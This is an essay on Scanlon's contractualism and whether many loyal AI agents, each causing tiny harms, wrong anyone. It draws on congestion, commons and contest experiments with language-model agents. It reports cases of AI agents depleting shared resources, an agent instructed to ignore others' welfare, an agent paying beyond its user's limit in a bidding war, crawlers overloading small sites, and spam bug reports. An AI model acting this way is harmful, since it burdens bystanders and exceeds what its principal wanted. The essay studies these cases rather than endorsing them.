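# Contractualism, Aggregation and the Small Harms Caused by Many Loyal AI Agents

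## Scanlon's test and agents that serve one person

Contractualism is a theory of right and wrong that the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). It holds that people should act only in ways they could justify to each person affected. It belongs to the social contract tradition, and its chief rival is utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever produces the most total well-being. A contractualist looks for the person with the strongest objection to an act, rather than summing gains and losses over everybody as a utilitarian does.

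AI agents are a problem for that second method. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for someone with little supervision, such as buying a concert ticket or moving a dental appointment, and millions of them may soon compete for the same tickets and the same dentists. Each could harm many strangers very slightly. A utilitarian can add up these harms, but a contractualist has to find a person whose own share is bad enough, and there may be no such person.

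### Rejecting a principle

Under Scanlon's formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* entry quotes in full, an act is wrong if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would disallow it. The principles are for "the general regulation of behaviour", and the agreement behind them is imaginary, though Scanlon stipulates that it is informed and unforced. The test is whether somebody could reasonably object, so an act can be wrong even if nobody does, as when the victim is too busy or too frightened to speak up.

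In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) takes "reasonably" to mean only what a person has sufficient reason to do, given a certain set of reasons. These include the ways in which living under a principle would affect her own life. They also include everyone else's corresponding reasons, since she too is looking for principles that others could not reasonably reject. In Peter Singer's example, a passer-by sees someone drowning in a pond. The passer-by has a reason to object to a duty of rescue, because rescuing people ruins clothes and takes time, but her reason is plainly not sufficient when compared with the drowning person's reason for wanting such a duty.

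In Scanlon's version of the social contract, people know who they are and what they stand to lose. John Rawls instead had his parties choose principles without knowing who they were, and followers of Thomas Hobbes see morality as a bargain among self-interested parties.

A *complaint* is a reason that a single person has, from her own position, for rejecting a principle. Its strength depends partly on the size of the burden. According to Parfit's *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, it may also depend on how badly off she already is and whether she brought the burden on herself. Loss of well-being is the obvious ground for a complaint, but not the only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares a principle that assigns burdens by race with one that assigns the same burdens at random. Someone burdened under the first principle loses no more than someone burdened under the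 second, but she has an additional objection to how the principle treats her. Scanlon does exclude appeals to the impersonal badness of an outcome, so a system's waste of resources is grounds for a complaint only if it burdens someone.

Complaints are also general. Scanlon works with *generic reasons*, which Martin, a commentator on the theory, describes as the reasons people in a certain situation plausibly have because of their position. Anyone who finds the last clinic appointment gone has a reason to mind the delay, and the complaint that goes with that position is equally strong whether the person enjoys waiting or is unusually impatient. Generality suits a test of principles rather than single acts, because a standing permission affects people's lives in ways that one act does not.

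The most important rule here is the one Parfit named the *individualist restriction*. A person rejecting a principle may appeal only to what it means for herself and for other single people, never to a sum over several of them. If two people each have a headache, their headaches count as two separate complaints of one headache each and can't be added into a larger one.

Together with the formula, the restriction suggests a simple procedure, *pairwise comparison*. Take a principle P that permits some conduct and an alternative Q that forbids it. Find the strongest complaint that any one person would have against P, then the strongest that any one person would have against Q, and set the two side by side. If the complaint against P is the stronger, someone can reasonably reject P. Writing c(P) for the complaint of a given person against P, and likewise for Q, the rule is:

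reject P in favour of Q when max c(P) > max c(Q)

This rule uses maximums where a utilitarian would use sums, so adding a thousand more people with the same complaint does not change the result. The symbols are convenient, but they suggest more precision than Scanlon claims. He doubts that reasons have weights apart from judgments about which reasons are sufficient against which others.

### The transmitter room

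Scanlon's best-known argument against adding up harms to different people uses the example of Jones, who is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station. Electrical equipment has fallen on his arm, mashing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers cannot free him without switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, which would interrupt a World Cup match that has a huge audience and an hour left to run. Jones's injury will not get worse if they wait. Scanlon asks whether they should wait until the match ends.

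Suppose Jones's hour of pain is ten thousand times as bad as one viewer missing fifteen minutes of football. A utilitarian who counts only these effects should then leave him there once the audience exceeds ten thousand. Even if his pain were ten million times as bad, a World Cup audience would still be large enough to outweigh it. The same is true of any finite ratio, given a large enough audience. Pairwise comparison weighs Jones's pain against each viewer's loss separately, so he should be rescued however many people are watching.

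This approach is attractive for more than giving the verdict many readers want. In *What We Owe to Many*, Suikkanen (2004) imagines trying to justify the decision to Jones himself. A viewer could tell him that she would hate to miss part of the match, but that is a feeble reason to give a man in his situation. The audience's combined disappointment would carry weight as an objection, but nobody feels it. Scanlon wrote in 1998 that the sum of the viewers' benefits "has no justificatory weight, since there is no individual who enjoys these benefits". Rawls had similarly charged utilitarians with ignoring the separateness of persons by treating losses in different lives as if one person suffered them all.

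Not everyone shares the intuition. Bertram (2006) reproduced the passage in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber during that year's tournament. He remarked that some members of the Harvard philosophy department might help Jones right away, but that the case failed as an appeal to commonly held convictions. He was at least partly joking, but the case gives a reader who would let the match finish no reason to accept the restriction. Parfit accepted the verdict about cases like Jones's but thought Scanlon had misdiagnosed the utilitarian's mistake.

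Scanlon has since changed his explanation. In the 2025 paper he still thinks the rescuers should switch the transmitter off, but he no longer reaches that conclusion by refusing to count the viewers. He argues that they start out with claims on the company, because it has led them to expect an uninterrupted match and may have taken their money for it. Jones's pain is clearly sufficient reason to disappoint them, so the company no longer has those obligations and the viewers have no such claims left to add up. If the company had promised nothing, a stranger's mere enjoyment would not outweigh great pain either. On this account, the size of the audience does matter when the company is choosing an hour for routine maintenance.

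This view is more flexible than the one in the 1998 book, but less tidy. Whether a viewer's interest is relevant now depends on the decision at hand and on the relationship between the parties, and Scanlon says he has no general account of relevance.

### Where numbers count

In 1998 Scanlon let the number of people affected break ties, and he suggested that it might also count when one burden is not much smaller than another. The standard example of a tie is a rescue at sea. The tide is rising around two rocks, with one swimmer on the first and five on the second, and a lifeguard has time to reach only one rock. Every swimmer has the same complaint against being left, which is that they would die, so comparing the complaints in pairs gives a tie. John Taurek, writing two decades before Scanlon's book, argued that in such cases the rescuer should toss a coin to give each person an even chance.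 Suikkanen finds that answer so clearly wrong that it would be a problem for any theory that led to it.

Scanlon's argument for saving the greater number starts with one swimmer on each of two rocks and a lifeguard who may go to either. A second swimmer is then added to one rock. If the lifeguard may still go to either, her presence has made no difference to what he may do, and she can object that the principle treats her life as if it were not at stake. Scanlon concludes that the lifeguard must save the two. Michael Otsuka replies that this objection does not give any single person a sufficient reason to reject the principle. Each of the two has a complaint exactly equal to that of the swimmer on the other rock, and making no difference to what the lifeguard may do is not a further burden on anyone's life.

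Scanlon now concedes this, and blames the strict form of pairwise comparison, which allowed a person to ignore all but one of the reasons on the other side. Suppose four swimmers, W, X, Y and Z, are on one rock and A, B and C are on another, and W objects to a principle that lets the lifeguard save the three. On Scanlon's revised view, the reasons A, B and C have to live count against her objection. But X, Y and Z would also live if she got her way, and their reasons counterbalance those of A, B and C. W's own reason to live is then unopposed, which is enough for her to reject the principle. The same reasoning works for X, Y and Z. Scanlon notes that it applies only where the burdens are equal. For unequal burdens, someone would first have to say how many of the smaller ones counterbalance one of the larger.

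The repair has an odd consequence, which Scanlon accepts. Reasons against rejecting a principle add up, because the objector has to take each into account, but reasons for rejecting it do not, because they belong to different people. The revision therefore keeps the core of the individualist restriction, since a person must still bring a complaint of her own. Other people's losses can make that complaint easier to uphold, but they cannot substitute for it.

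### Loyal agents and diffuse harm

AI agents raise the question of who could bring a complaint under Scanlon's test. The *principal* is the person or organisation an AI agent acts for. A *loyal agent* is an AI agent that advances its principal's interests, within the law, and gives little or no weight to effects on others. The legal limit is a natural minimum. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) proposes, as a starting point for oversight, that an agent should do nothing that would be illegal for its user to do. The same article describes an assistant that could find its user a better mobile phone contract, authorise the switch and cancel the old one.

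Products of this kind are already on sale. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) report in *Designing Loyalty* that Amazon, Google, OpenAI and several other companies have built agents into browsers and apps since early 2025, for tasks such as ordering groceries, rescheduling doctor's appointments and managing personal finances. Amazon's "Buy for Me", launched in April 2025, buys goods from other companies' websites for shoppers.

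Genasci Smith and colleagues worry that developers will steer these agents towards the developers' own commercial interests, and they want the law to impose a duty to act in the user's best interests within the delegated task. The duty is meant to stop agents from betraying their users, but an agent that met it perfectly could still be a nuisance to everyone else.

Loyalty can still be reasonably defended on impartial grounds. A representative who attends to one person's affairs can learn what she needs and press for it better than an official who must weigh everyone's needs. If everybody has such a representative, nobody's interests go without an advocate. Defence lawyers work on roughly this division of labour. The case weakens if some people have much better representatives than others, or if the competition between representatives uses up much of what they are competing for.

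That second possibility includes *diffuse harm*, which is harm produced by many separate acts that each add little or nothing to anyone's burden. Such harm existed long before software. Scanlon quotes Parfit on polluting acts that each cost other people less than ten cents, or take less than a minute off their lives, and that seem trivial on their own.

For a version with agents, imagine one million people who all need places in a public booking system, such as one for clinic appointments. Each has a loyal agent that checks for openings more often than its principal would and reserves a place early in case she wants it. One extra check slows the system imperceptibly. One early reservation may delay a stranger's appointment slightly, or may delay no one's. All of this is legal, and each agent is doing what its principal got it for.

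The permissive principle lets every agent press its principal's advantage without regard to the combined effect. A person who objects to one agent's extra check has almost nothing to complain about, while that agent's principal has a modest but real complaint against a ban, which would deprive her of an advocate. The million people affected cannot object as a group, because no single person bears the total harm. If every agent is loyal and each act is nearly harmless, it is unclear who has a complaint strong enough to reject the permission.

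## Congestion and the depletion of shared resources

Agents can each serve their principals well and still leave all of them worse off. The English economist Arthur Pigou described the standard example in 1920, and textbooks now present it with simpler numbers.

### Pigou's two roads

Two roads lead from a suburb to a city. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow one takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it, so it takes fifteen minutes if a quarter of them do and an hour if they all do. Every driver has a loyal agent that picks the faster road.

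The narrow road never takes more than an hour, so no agent has a reason to pick the wide one. They all pick the narrow road, x rises to 1, and every trip takes 60 minutes. Game theorists call this an equilibrium because no agent can save time by switching alone.

Now suppose that someone could assign the drivers to roads. The average trip, in hours, would be

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = 1 − x + x²

which is lowest when x is one half. Half the drivers then take 30 minutes, the other half take 60, and the average is 45. The *price of anarchy* is the average cost when everyone chooses for herself, divided by the lowest average that any assignment could achieve. Here it is 60/45, or 4/3.

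Each agent contributes very little to this. With a million drivers on the narrow road, one who left it would shorten every other driver's trip by a millionth of an hour, or 3.6 milliseconds, saving them an hour in total. She would neither gain nor lose time by leaving, since the wide road also takes an hour, but as soon as others followed her, she would do better to go back.

The drivers themselves bear the whole loss, which averages fifteen minutes each but is unevenly spread. Under the best assignment, half of them save thirty minutes and the other half save nothing, so a driver who would always be assigned the wide road loses nothing when everyone chooses freely. Taking turns would spread the saving evenly. Either way, keeping people on the wide road requires a toll, a cap or some other rule, because they can always save time by leaving it.

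The ratio can be much higher than 4/3 if delay rises more steeply with use. Suppose the narrow road took x¹⁰ hours instead, so that it stayed fast until it was nearly full. Loyal agents would still crowd onto it, and everyone would still take an hour. The best assignment would send about 79 percent of drivers down the narrow road, which would take them between five and six minutes, and the average across all drivers would be 17 minutes. The price of anarchy would be about 3.5. Computer systems often behave like this modified road, with response times that barely change until demand gets close to capacity. In the booking example, extra checks could go unnoticed for months before the system slowed sharply.

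The agents in Pigou's example know the travel times and choose correctly for their principals, so the harm comes from their loyalty alone and not from mistakes. Experiments with real language models are less clear-cut.

### Fifty agents on two identical roads

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) changed the roads so that loyalty should do no harm. The two roads were identical, and each took 20 + 80n/N minutes when n of the N commuters used it. An equal split is an equilibrium and gives everyone 60 minutes, the best possible average, so the price of anarchy is 1.

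The researchers used 50 agents, all running on GPT-5.4-mini. Each agent saw its own routes and travel times for the past five days, along with a daily traffic message. When the message only named the road that had been less crowded, trips averaged 64 minutes. The researchers then added a warning that many drivers would probably see the same message and switch. The average rose to 95 minutes, with about 96 percent of the agents on one road.

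The agents' stated reasons often mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. They seem to have avoided the empty road because they expected everyone else to take it, and it stayed empty for 100 rounds. At a split of 47 to 3, an agent on the crowded road took 95 minutes, but would have taken 26 if it alone had switched. An agent that keeps its principal on the crowded road is serving her badly, whatever its instructions.

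Ezaki and colleagues attribute the congestion to the agents' similarity. Copies of one model interpret a message in the same way, so a mistake that would cancel out among varied drivers causes a traffic jam. Their results with people fit this explanation, since some people habitually followed the reports and others habitually did the opposite. Twelve groups of 20 people, some given the warning and others plain travel times, averaged about 62 minutes. Among the 50 agents, congestion was lowest when the researchers warned only 12 and gave the rest the previous day's travel times.

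Poor reasoning is an alternative explanation, since every agent could see its own bad commutes. Turning on the model's reasoning setting cut the average trip under the warning to between 70 and 75 minutes. But agents running a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, locked onto one road in all ten runs at its default reasoning setting, including the five runs without the warning. Claude Haiku and Gemini agents also shifted towards avoidance, though the warning added only about three and five minutes to their trips, respectively. Ezaki and colleagues have not run the most direct test, which would be to give one message to a group of different models. It is a separate, moral question whether acting in step with a million copies changes what any one agent ought to do.

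The researchers also put people and agents on the same roads, in 24 rooms of 20 seats each. All the rooms received the warning. The average travel times, in minutes, were:

| Agents in the room | Agent seats | Human seats | Whole room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.2 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 66.5 | 57.2 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 80.2 | 43.5 | 71.0 |

The people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. In the rooms with 15 agents, the people's trips were more than 15 minutes shorter than under an equal split, while the agents' trips were 20 minutes longer. If each agent had been driving a principal to work, AI users would have been worse off and people without agents better off, which is the reverse of the usual worry about loyal agents. The agents had no passengers, however, and Ezaki and colleagues treat harm to clients as a hypothesis for later tests. A real passenger who lost 20 minutes every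 morning would have a complaint of her own that didn't depend on adding in anyone else's.

### Scarcity and sophistication

Six months earlier, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) had examined a resource with room for only C agents. Seven agents ran on very small language models, with 124 million to 410 million parameters. In each round, each agent either tried to use the resource or held back. If no more than C agents tried, those who tried scored a point and the others lost one. If more than C tried, the scoring was reversed. The agents saw recent demand but not the capacity.

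Johnson compared populations of increasingly sophisticated agents. In the simplest, identical agents flipped a coin weighted so that, on average, demand matched capacity. Agents in the most sophisticated population used different models, learned from their results and could form factions with agents of a similar disposition. When the resource could serve fewer than about half the agents, the coin-flippers overloaded it least often. Above that point, the sophisticated populations did better and brought overload close to zero. Johnson recommends identical, cheap software for seven electric cars sharing two charging stations, but varied models that learn for seven cars sharing five stations.

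The factions explain much of this. The agents typically split into factions of three, three and one, and members of the same faction tend to try for the resource at the same time. Three cars arriving at once overload two chargers, but five chargers can easily serve them.

This experiment cannot fully support the paper's title, because the "more intelligent" populations had more variety and more learning but no more capable language models. The coin-flippers also had an advantage, since sending each of seven cars to two chargers with probability 2/7 relies on knowing the capacity and the number of cars, which the other agents did not know. However, Johnson reports that a separate study of large commercial models in the same kind of game found that the more capable models did worse.

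The claim that some individuals profit from the failure also needs qualifying, because most of their wins came from staying away from the resource. With room for only one agent, the most sophisticated population overloaded the resource in 91.5 percent of rounds, compared with about 26 percent if agents had decided by independent coin flips. Agents of the favoured disposition still won 84 percent of the time, but an agent can win an overloaded round only by holding back. Such a win counts as a success in the game, but it would leave the owner of an electric car with an empty battery in the morning.

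How the loss is distributed therefore depends on the shared resource. A driver who misses a charging slot waits for another. Johnson also mentions hospital monitors and infusion pumps that share a wireless channel, where an overload could delay a critical alert. One patient might bear nearly all of that harm, and contractualism can easily account for her complaint.

### A stock that regrows

A traffic jam clears by evening, but the loss from fishing carries over into later months because fish caught today cannot breed. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim around this problem. Five agents share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch and then discuss the results. The remaining stock doubles, up to the lake's capacity, but never recovers if it falls below five tons.

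The group can safely take 50 tons a month from a full lake, or ten tons per agent. If one agent takes eleven, 49 tons remain and grow to 98. To refill the lake, the group must catch 48 tons the following month instead of 50, which reduces each agent's catch by 0.4 tons if they share the cut equally. The agent that took the extra ton is still 0.6 tons ahead, while the other four have each lost 0.4 tons and the group has lost one ton overall.

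With a million users and a proportionally larger lake, the incentive to take extra fish is stronger. A user who takes an extra ton keeps almost all of it, and each of the others loses about two grams of fish.

If nobody cuts back, one extra ton caught in the first month is enough to destroy the fishery. With everyone catching ten tons a month as before, the shortfall doubles each month, and the stock at the start of each month falls from 98 tons to 96, 92, 84, 68 and then 36. In the seventh month the agents try to catch 50 tons, but the lake holds only 36.

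Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models on the lake and on two equivalent problems, a shared pasture and a polluted river. The best, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for the full twelve months in 53.3 percent of runs. Many of the others destroyed it in the first month. The agents that overfished in those groups bore the loss themselves, averaging 20 tons of fish each when careful fishing would have given them 120 over the year.

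Most of the agents seem to have been unable to work out what their fishing would do to the lake, which explains these collapses better than loyalty does. The researchers had worded the instructions to encourage neither greed nor cooperation. When they asked models to choose a catch without any group discussion, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30 percent of the time.

In a variation closer to the case of a loyal agent, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into sustainable habits before a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent, and the average catch per agent fell from 66 tons to about 35. Piatti and colleagues describe one run in which the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less, so a selfish instruction did not always ruin the group.

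The researchers also tried a method from moral philosophy, asking what would happen if everybody did the same. They added a sentence telling the agents that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. On average, groups then lasted four months longer and each agent caught 29 more tons of fish. The sentence also gave the agents the safe limit, which many of them could not calculate, so the experiment cannot show whether the moral reasoning or the number caused the improvement.

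The results held up in a small replication, *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025), which repeated the fishery simulation with three runs per setting. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o lasted the year without the extra sentence, as did DeepSeek-V3, which was new to the test. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month without the sentence but lasted all twelve months with it.

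Curvo and colleagues then reversed the problem: the agents had to give something up to clear rubbish from a shared house. The mathematics was the same as in the fishery, yet GPT-4o-mini now got through the full year without extra help. Self-interest can't explain the difference, since the incentives had not changed. The researchers suggest loss aversion as an explanation, and note that the agents in the house began to discuss taking turns, as people do with chores.

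All of these models are old now, and some recent work gives agents more power to help themselves. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a version of GovSim in which five agents write binding rules as short computer programs and vote on them. The agents voted down laws they had written that would have saved the group, including some that would have removed members. A law that removes a member replaces a loss for everyone with a catastrophe for one, and pairwise comparison would start with the member removed.

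### Short-sighted agents and selfish ones

It matters for the permissive principle whether agents ruin a resource because they are loyal or because they are bad at being loyal. If incompetence is the cause, better agents might fix the problem without any new duty to strangers.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which four agents each managed one user's electricity, with instructions to keep that user's supply running. Each user needed 10 kilowatt-hours a night and could cover 7.25 from daytime surplus, which left 2.75 to find elsewhere, for instance in a shared reserve. The agents could not communicate, but their instructions mentioned that heavy use might reduce the group's future capacity.

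The reserve regrew like a fish population. If it held S out of a capacity of K, it gained rS(1 − S/K) in a round, where r is the growth rate. The gain is greatest when the reserve is half full and zero when it is empty. A real battery doesn't recharge this way, and the researchers present the reserve as a stylised resource, not a model of a power system.

Groups of GPT, Gemini and Grok agents all kept the reserve healthy when its peak regrowth covered the 11 kilowatt-hours that the four users needed in total. The researchers then slowed the regrowth until the users needed 20 percent more than the reserve could regrow at its peak. The agents could still have sustained the reserve by cutting some flexible use, but they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs.

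As a result, the users had to buy electricity from the grid, more than 93 percent of it in the second half of the 24 rounds. Each user bought roughly 4 to 10 of the 240 kilowatt-hours she needed over the whole period. So a resource can collapse completely while each user loses only a few percent of her supply, provided she has something else to fall back on, which the agents in GovSim did not because they had only one lake.

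Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated how purely self-interested users would have acted, depending on how much they cared about the future. If each round counted for 95 percent as much as the one before it, selfish users would have preserved the reserve. At 90 percent, they would have drained it, much as the language models did. By this calculation, the agents failed their own principals because they were short-sighted, and a patient loyal agent would have done better for everyone. The calculation is approximate and considers only simple, fixed strategies. Asking the models to reason harder helped Gemini considerably but didn't help the other two.

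This counts in favor of loyalty, but it probably depends on the size of the group. With four users, each bears about a quarter of any damage she does to the reserve, so a patient agent has reason to hold back for its user's sake alone. If there are a million users, each bears only about a millionth of the damage she does, and her agent can gain almost nothing for her by holding back, however patient it is.

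The evidence on group size comes from *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), in which Willis, Zhao and colleagues varied loyalty itself. They asked three models to write strategies for several games, sometimes with a selfish attitude and sometimes with a collective one, and then to turn the strategies into code. In one game, players drew on a stock that regrew. Each player could take a restrained share or twice as much, and if everyone took the larger share, the stock vanished in a single round.

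Under the payoff rules, a greedy player's effect on the stock depends on the size of the group. Starting from a full stock, one greedy player in an otherwise restrained group of four cuts the next round's stock by about 16 percent. In a group of 64, the cut is less than 1 percent. The greedy player doubles its own take for that round in both cases.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could see how well other people's agents were doing and tended to copy the successful ones. In groups of four, welfare settled 91 percent of the way from the worst possible total to the best, and more than half of the users kept collective agents. In groups of 64, it settled at 15 percent, and about four in five users had selfish agents. The users who switched to selfish agents were copying what had worked for others, but nearly all of them ended up poorer than they could have been.

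Selfishness did not cause all of the failures. In groups of 64, Gemini's strategies reached only half of the possible welfare even when all of them had the collective attitude. Claude's and GPT's collective strategies did well in groups of every size, and their losses came from the growing share of selfish agents. The study is therefore the clearest experimental evidence that loyalty, as distinct from incompetence, can cause harm. But the game is simple, its players cannot talk, and its users care only about payoffs. Willis and colleagues offer the results as indications of risk rather than predictions.

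In nearly all of these cases, the people harmed are those whose agents caused the harm. A driver who objects to the traffic is part of it, and her agent does to other drivers what their agents do to her. Outside the laboratory, the victims can be bystanders. Willis and colleagues mention AI web crawlers, programs that collect training data, which overloaded small code-hosting sites and knocked some of them offline. The people who ran those sites could complain about the crawlers without having sent any themselves.

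## Bidding wars and contests of effort

A navigation agent slows other drivers only as a side effect of picking the faster road. When two agents seek the same flat for their principals, anything one does to improve its own principal's chances worsens the other's. Each agent therefore has a reason to do slightly more than its rival. Economists study this escalation as a *contest*, in which several people put effort into winning a prize and the losers cannot recover theirs.

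### Tullock's raffle

The economist Gordon Tullock published the standard model of these contests in 1980. Each rival's chance of winning equals her share of the total effort. It works like a raffle in which people can buy as many tickets as they like, but the money spent on tickets is wasted.

Take N equal rivals and a prize worth V to each of them. If one rival spends x while the others spend Y between them, she can expect to gain

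V · x/(x + Y) − x

Spending one more unit raises the first term by VY/(x + Y)² and costs her 1, so she keeps going until the two are equal. Since the rivals are alike, they all spend the same amount, and Y is (N − 1)x. The condition becomes

V(N − 1)x/(Nx)² = 1, which gives x = (N − 1)V/N²

Together, N rivals spend (N − 1)V/N, where V is the value of the prize. Two rivals spend half the prize's value, ten spend 90 percent of it and a hundred spend 99 percent.

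For a prize of $1,000, two rivals would spend $250 each. They would have the same even chance if they spent a dollar each, but then either could raise her chance to 95 percent by spending another $20. A hundred rivals would spend $9.90 each on a one-in-a-hundred chance, which is worth $10. Together they waste $990, but nobody loses more than $9.90. One rival's share of the blame is even smaller. If she dropped out and the others spent the same as before, each of the other 99 would gain about ten cents. A large contest therefore causes diffuse harm, and pairwise comparison would reveal only small complaints.

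The 99 percent figure assumes that each unit of effort costs the same. If the cost rises with the square of effort, rivals in Tullock's contest waste half as much. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) uses that cost in a different model, where rivals waste a larger share when the prize is larger. The figures also assume that effort is useless except for winning, which is rarely quite true.

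### When effort costs almost nothing

In Tullock's contest, agents would not cut this waste by lowering the cost of effort. If a unit of effort costs c, each rival buys (N − 1)V/(N²c) units, so the total she spends does not depend on c. If the cost of an application falls to a hundredth of what it was, everyone sends a hundred times as many.

Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, reach a similar result for *signalling*, where people take costly actions to show how able they are. In their main case, the share of the benefit that a person burns is

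β/(β + σ)

Here β measures how steeply rewards rise with apparent ability, and σ measures how quickly the cost of signalling falls as real ability rises. The formula does not include the general difficulty of the task, because making an exam proportionally easier for everyone only leads candidates to do more of whatever it tests. In a winner-take-all tournament, the simplest version of the model gives (N − 1)/N, the same fraction as Tullock's.

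However, an AI agent probably does not help everybody in proportion. If it helps weak writers more than strong ones, σ falls. With β at 1, cutting σ from 1 to 0.25 raises the waste from 50 to 80 percent. If strong writers lose their advantage altogether, a good application is no longer evidence of its writer's ability.

Neither formula includes the person who has to read the applications. If each rival sends a hundred times as many applications for the same money, and each application takes as long to read as before, the reader has a hundred times as much work. She can read less carefully, but then careful applicants lose some of the benefit of their care.

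### Money that changes hands

Tullock's raffle is wasteful because the organiser burns the takings, whereas the seller in an ordinary auction keeps them. If two agents bid a $100 concert ticket up to $180, the extra $80 passes from the buyer to the seller, so it is not an overall loss in the way that an evening spent on a hopeless application is. Payments to an AI company are partly a transfer and partly a loss, because the company keeps its profit but uses up electricity.

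The distinction between transfers and waste matters less to a contractualist than to someone who adds up gains and losses. A buyer who loses $80 has the same complaint whether the seller keeps the money or burns it. But a seller who keeps it has an $80 reason to want bidding wars allowed, while wasted effort benefits nobody, so a complaint about waste usually faces less opposition. A transfer can still ground a serious complaint. Tenants lose a great deal when their agents bid up the rent until one of them has to leave her home, even if the landlord gains every dollar.

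Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, mention a hypothetical agent that exceeds its user's wishes by getting into a bidding war and paying far more than she wanted. An agent that stopped at her limit would avoid that fault but could still drive the winner's price up to that limit.

### Cover letters at the press of a button

Some of the best evidence on what happens when effort becomes easy comes from Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs by offering a price and writing a cover letter. In April 2023 the site gave workers on its more expensive membership plans a button that wrote a letter to fit the job. Employers could not tell who had used it. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied 5.8 million bids for about 114,000 jobs over eight months, comparing workers who had the button with workers who did not, before and after its launch. They measured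 how well a letter fitted a job by the overlap in keywords.

Workers with the button sent better-fitting letters. Their chance of a callback (a private message from the employer) rose by about 5 percent, though that estimate is fragile. The correlation between a well-fitted letter and a callback fell by 52 percent. It fell even for letters written without the button, so workers who still tailored every letter themselves got less credit for it. Employers relied more on the site's reputation scores, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22 percent. That probably favours established workers over newcomers.

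Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in how many jobs employers filled, but they call this result preliminary. The site also limited how far the contest could escalate, since free members could send six bids a month and workers on the cheapest plan with the button could send 100. In 2025, LinkedIn reported that job applications had risen 45 percent in a year, which many people blame on generative AI.

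The old letters took work to write, but they were also useful. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same site to simulate a market in which written applications carry no information about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often than before, and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Much of this change only moves work from one person to another, but employers also end up with less able workers. The simulation removes the signal completely, which goes further than anything Cui and colleagues observed.

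### Racing and refusing to budge

In a race, unlike in a raffle, a tiny lead can win the whole prize. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built mostly at Microsoft, in which customers' agents buy from agents representing restaurants or contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent was told to find the business that met all of her requirements at the lowest price.

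The agents chose the first offer they received 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave an offer a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although the advantage was smaller in the mildest case, where GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent. They warn of "an arms race for response speed", because a restaurant would gain more by replying faster than by improving its food.

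No such race took place in the experiment. The businesses could not invest in speed, and the agents did not learn from earlier rounds. Agents that take the first offer also serve their customers poorly, and models newer than those of 2025 may do better.

A race can start even without that bias wherever the rule is first come, first served. Suppose that in the booking example all one million agents check for openings once an hour. An agent that checks every minute will beat the rest to most cancellations, so the others start checking every minute too, and then one of them switches to every second. Once they all check every second, each principal has the same chance of getting a cancellation as at the start, but the booking system receives a million checks a second instead of about 280.

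Bargaining can escalate in a different way, through the choice of negotiator. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) build on Thomas Schelling's insight that a person may get a better deal by sending a negotiator who is less eager to agree than she is. It is hard to hire a human who is exactly stubborn enough, but people may be able to choose an AI agent's preferences much more freely. Hadfield and Koh therefore imagine a game in which people first choose their agents' preferences and then let the agents bargain. Both sides might choose ever tougher agents and destroy the gains from trade.

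Suppose a buyer would pay up to $1,000 for a piano and its owner would accept anything above $600. If they split the difference, the price is $800 and each is $200 better off. The buyer can do better by telling her agent to refuse any price above $760. The owner can do the same by setting a minimum of $840. If both do this, there is no sale, and each loses the $200 gain without the other receiving it. An owner who learned of the buyer's limit before setting a minimum would do better to accept $760, so the deadlock happens only if both sides commit before learning the other's limit or misjudge each other. Hadfield and Koh present the danger as a theoretical possibility and have not measured how often it would happen.

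The buyer and the owner each have a real complaint about the lost $200, but it is awkward for either to press it because both were relying on the same permission to be stubborn.

### Too many letters for one desk

The person who has to read the submissions is often not a competitor. In open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, that person is a *maintainer*, often a volunteer, who decides which bug reports and code changes to accept. Contributors may want a cash reward or a public record of their work to show employers. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) describes a tragedy of the commons in which low-quality AI submissions take little effort to produce but a lot to review.

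Daniel Stenberg's project curl, a tool for transferring data, has perhaps thirty billion installations. In 2019 it began paying for reports of security flaws. By the time of the tally in *curl bug-bounty stats*, it had received 477 reports, about six a month, and had confirmed 15.4 percent of them as vulnerabilities. The confirmed share later fell below 5 percent as large numbers of AI-written reports arrived. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the payments would stop on 31 January and wrote that the time spent debunking false reports was "completely wasted".

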